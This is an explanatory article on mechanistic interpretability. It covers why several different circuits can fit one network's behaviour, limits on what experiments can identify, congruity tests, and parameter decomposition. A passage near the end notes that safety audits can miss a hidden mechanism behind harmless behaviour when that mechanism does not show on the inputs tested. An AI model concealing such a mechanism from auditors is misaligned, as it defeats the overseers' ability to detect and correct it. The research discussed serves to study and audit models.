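The neurons `u` and `v` alone give the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, and so do `w` and `t` alone. The two circuits share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. One checks for `a` without `b` or `b` without `a`, while the other checks for at least one input but not both. The whole network does both and adds the results, so neither circuit fully describes it.

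The last two rows show that unfamiliar inputs may not identify the original structure. The whole network gives the same answer as `w` and `t` ("true") at (0.5, 0.5), but the same answer as `u` and `v` at (0, 10).

A series of forum posts in 2026 reported similar conflicts in a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR. The researchers tested every subcircuit, and several gave the right answer on all four inputs. The two leading candidates still agreed with the full network about equally well when the researchers added noise to the inputs or multiplied them by ten. When they trained the full network again without noise, the tests gave conflicting rankings, as one subcircuit coped better with noise and another with inputs outside the training range.

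The researchers then altered neurons that the full network shared with a candidate, keeping the values within their normal range. One of the two leading candidates predicted the effects slightly better than the other. When the researchers pushed the neurons excluded from a candidate to extreme values, every candidate failed, so those neurons could still affect the answer.

In a further test, they copied a candidate circuit's values from a run on one input into a run on another, and did the same with the rest of the network. The results clearly favoured one set of neurons. But circuits with those neurons but different connections all received the same scores, so the interventions narrowed the choice without identifying a single circuit.

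Which neurons a test finds also depends on the kind of intervention. In the hand-built network with `a` = 1 and `b` = 0, setting `u` to zero lowers `y` from 2 to 1, so the answer is still "true". Setting `w` to zero has the same effect. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither was needed. If the inputs are instead `a` = `b` = 0, all four neurons are at zero, and giving either `u` or `w` its earlier value of 1 is enough to make the answer "true", so this test finds both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes this as a general property of parallel pathways. In a chain where every component is necessary, by contrast, disrupting components finds more of them than restoring them does.

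### Alternative circuits in larger networks

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when these alternatives arise, also using small networks and Boolean tasks. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, which suggests the problem may be worse in large models. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. On simpler tasks, networks tended to use one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

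*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits in language models. Each part of a circuit contributes to the output, and the contributions add up. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of parts that some very different sets of parts must have nearly the same sum. If the right answer scores higher than the others by some margin, a small difference in the sum does not change the prediction. The paper proves that a task can therefore have several circuits with little overlap, all faithful to the same behaviour. The proof does not show how often a researcher would come across such circuits.

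*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures this in pretrained language models from three families as they answer ordinary questions. It tests every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would report as the explanation. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is surprising given the proof, since a confident answer has a larger margin and should tolerate more variation. The paper and the proof may be counting different kinds of alternative.

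Two circuits can also be two versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports on research that followed circuits in the Pythia family of language models over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the alternative circuits it found, and they were not interchangeable in function. A researcher who finds a second circuit for a task therefore has to test whether it works differently or uses other components to carry out the same mechanism.

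### What an experiment can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a mathematical account of when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. Suppose the claim is true of the actual mechanism θ. Among all the mechanisms for which the claim is false, some rival θ' is the hardest to tell apart from θ. The information distance `D*` is the average evidence that one trial provides against that rival, if the researcher chooses the best mix of experiments:

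```
D* = max over w, min over θ', of   Σ_a  w_a · KL( P_θ(a) || P_θ'(a) )
```

Here `w_a` is the share of trials the researcher assigns to experiment `a`, and `P_θ(a)` gives the probability of each possible result if the mechanism is θ. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose a method is sure to confirm the claim eventually if it is true, and has a probability of at most α of confirming it if it is false. The method then needs at least `log(1/α) / D*` trials on average. If α is 0.05, the numerator is about 3, so a distance `D*` of 0.1 requires at least about 30 trials on average. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough.

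The distance can be zero for experiments that use only inputs and outputs. He and colleagues built one network of four noisy units connected in loops and another in which signals pass along a chain without loops. At the moment the researchers read the output, the two networks have exactly the same output probabilities for every input. Recording one internal unit gives 20 to 1 odds in favour of the right candidate after about 17 trials, and reaching those odds takes about four trials when all four units are recorded. These figures are for a choice between two known candidates, and ruling out every possible rival could take longer.

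Recordings alone can also be insufficient. In another of their networks, two hidden units affected the recorded units only through the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the researchers recorded. The researchers could tell such pairs apart only after setting one of the hidden units to a chosen value.

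This is relevant to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) because imitating every layer's output is a way of matching recordings, and Lange and colleagues' CLT imitated those outputs while having the wrong connections.

He and colleagues also used interventions to measure circuits. They replaced the activations of a few components with those from a different input and recorded how often the answer changed to match that input. They defined a network's circuit size as the smallest number of components for which the rate of such changes exceeded a chosen threshold.

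Thirty recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones all reached 100 per cent accuracy, but their circuits varied in size. With a threshold of 90 per cent, ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had one of three, and one had one of four.

The researchers also tested the language model GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, the units that make up the attention component. Each of the other five models needed two, and only one pair of its 144 heads was enough. A strict definition can therefore sometimes leave a single smallest circuit.

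But the result depends on the threshold. At 95 per cent, some of the five models needed three heads. In one of them, the circuit at that threshold grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training.

The method certified 220 of 223 claims about seven larger language models, which had up to 7.6 billion parameters. Nearly all of these claims were about circuits. A claim that a circuit has at most two heads is true if at least one such pair works. Certifying it does not rule out a second pair that also works or show what the heads compute.

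Researchers can also test a replacement model with interventions, changing one of its features and observing the effect on the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the test partly independent of the replacement. If the replacement misrepresented the original's computation, it would tend to predict effects that did not occur. The independence is limited because the replacement supplies the list of features to change, so researchers won't think to intervene on a step for which it has no feature.

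### Comparing sets of implementations

Even good interventions don't settle how similar two computations must be to count as the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They accept that one algorithm can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many algorithms, conclude that comparing individual pairs makes no sense, and compare sets instead. An interpretation describes the steps a network takes, and its implementations are all the networks that fit the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

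How strict this is depends on how detailed the interpretations are. Every network with the right outputs implements an interpretation that specifies only the output for each input, but only one network implements an interpretation that specifies every weight. Similarly, the two door-opening functions from the first section are the same program when described as control-flow graphs but different programs when described as C statements. We therefore have to choose a level of detail before we can say whether a replacement model uses the network's mechanism.

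Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their test, called congruity, does not require a written interpretation of either network:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task.
2. Check whether the two variants of the first network have more similar activations to each other than one of them has to a variant of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
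3. Make the same check starting from the second network.
4. Repeat this `n` times, and let `s` be the number of checks in which a network's own variants were the more similar pair.

```
congruity = 1 - | s/n - 1 |
```

Each round has two checks, so `s/n` lies between 0 and 2. If both networks implement the same interpretation, a network's own variants should be the more similar pair about half the time, so `s/n` and congruity should both be about 1. If a network's own variants are always the more similar pair, `s/n` is 2 and congruity is 0.

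The researchers first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and check the result and two that detect duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a network and generated 100 variants of it, all with at least 96 per cent accuracy. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the test could distinguish methods that the networks' accuracy could not.

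They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentence-completion task with John and Mary, because earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and averaged 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be, given the difference in activations between the networks:

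```
d_interp  ≤  κ_1 + κ_2 + d_repr + 2ω + δ_1 + δ_2 + Δ
d_interp  ≥  ( d_repr - δ_1 - δ_2 - Δ ) / ( L + 1 )
```

`d_interp` is the greatest distance from any implementation of one interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. `d_repr` is the difference in activations, and each `κ` measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can vary. The terms `ω`, `δ` and `Δ` allow for approximation errors and differences in the networks' outputs. `L` limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its activations.

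The second line means that very different activations imply different interpretations. The first means that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but only if the `κ` terms are small. Even if `d_repr` and all the errors were zero, the interpretations could be up to 1 apart if each `κ` were 0.5.

This is a serious limitation for judging replacement models, because they are trained to produce activations like the original's. Comparing layer outputs could not have shown that the CLT on the hand-built network skipped a step.

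The test also requires knowing which parts of a network do not affect the task. For the language models, the researchers took this information from published circuits. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the score.

### Requiring a counterpart in the weights

Lucius Bushnaq has suggested a stricter standard, which a colleague described in a forum discussion. Whenever a researcher removes part of an explanation, some change to the original network's weights should have the same effect. A matching change to the activations would be too easy to find, because the researcher could calculate the altered explanation's output and paste it into the network, however bad the explanation was.

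The forum discussion gives the example of a layer that multiplies two numbers by 5:

```
5  0
0  5
```

Suppose the layer's inputs represent 108 concepts, each as a different direction in the plane. A transcoder might learn one feature for each concept and reproduce the outputs well. Removing one feature should make the output zero for that concept and leave the outputs for the other 107 unchanged. No change to the matrix can do this, because at least two of the remaining directions lie along different lines, and a matrix that multiplies both by 5 must multiply every direction by 5, including the removed concept's. By Bushnaq's standard, the layer has one mechanism that handles all the concepts, and the list of 108 features misdescribes it.

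The colleague suspects that transcoders and similar methods cannot meet this standard. Bushnaq and colleagues give a related reason for doubt. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates, so its features are hard to relate to the layer's weights.

However, a feature that copies a single neuron could pass, because removing it corresponds to setting that neuron's output weights to zero. In the late layers of all six Gemma 3 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, such features accounted for almost all of the match with the original's Jacobian. But a researcher could have studied those neurons without a transcoder.

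The standard also needs a rule about which changes to the weights are allowed. Without its datapoint feature, the simplified transcoder for Olah's absolute-value layer has two ReLU features for each number, just as the original layer has two ReLU units. Anyone could rewrite the layer's weights to copy the remaining features exactly. A matching change therefore exists, even though the original layer had nothing corresponding to the datapoint feature.

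Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because it only removes parts of the weights that are already there. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column vector and a row vector:

```
W  =  u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + ...
```

They train the pieces so that as few as possible matter for any one input, and so that removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged. Testing only the removal of all the apparently unneeded pieces together could miss pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3.

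There are too many combinations to try them all. An earlier version of the method tried random ones, while the new version searches for the partial removals that do the most damage. This makes the test harder to pass by luck, but the search can still miss the worst case.

Parameter decomposition sets a stronger condition than Bushnaq's proposal. For a network with three mechanisms, the proposal requires a suitable set of weights for every combination of mechanisms that a researcher might keep. Parameter decomposition also requires the weights of the separate mechanisms to add up to those of the whole network.

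Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They report that the method balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did. As a first test of the method's practical value, they used what they had learned to rewrite by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions. They could not check the pieces against the model's true mechanisms, because nobody knows what those are.

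### Which uses need the network's own mechanism

A replacement with a different mechanism is good enough for predicting a network's outputs on familiar inputs if its own outputs match. Either half of the hand-built XOR network would be enough for inputs of 0 and 1. Current replacement models of language models often fail to match the original model's outputs even on familiar inputs.

Olah is particularly concerned that a different mechanism may generalise differently outside the training data. This does not always happen, as the simplified one-step version of Lange and colleagues' network also matched the original between the training inputs. But someone with only the training inputs could not have known how far the agreement would extend.

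The effect of an edit depends more directly on the mechanism, as with the decompiled functions that print numbers and the one-step network. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a practical obstacle, because engineers need to know which weights to edit if they want to change a model's behaviour precisely.

Safety audits can also depend on the mechanism. He et al. mention audits that look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour. If that mechanism does not affect the model's outputs on the inputs used in the audit, those outputs cannot reveal it. A replacement model trained only on such inputs would also be unlikely to learn it.

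None of these uses requires the explanation to be unique. Olah distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness from simplicity and points out that several descriptions can be true of one mechanism. For example, a network may represent something with a continuous range of values, and a transcoder may approximate it with many separate features. The result is harder to read than necessary, but it does not mislead as a wrong mechanism does.

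Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, whereas people who want to understand it do. On this view, a researcher who plans to edit a model should judge an explanation by whether it predicts the effects of such edits. The choice between two explanations makes no practical difference if they always predict the same effects. When their predictions differ, the researcher can make the edit in the original network and see which is right. An analyst choosing between two possible sources for one binary cannot run such an experiment.

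This works only for edits and inputs that someone can try in advance. Two explanations that have passed every test so far may still predict different behaviour on an input the network first receives after release.
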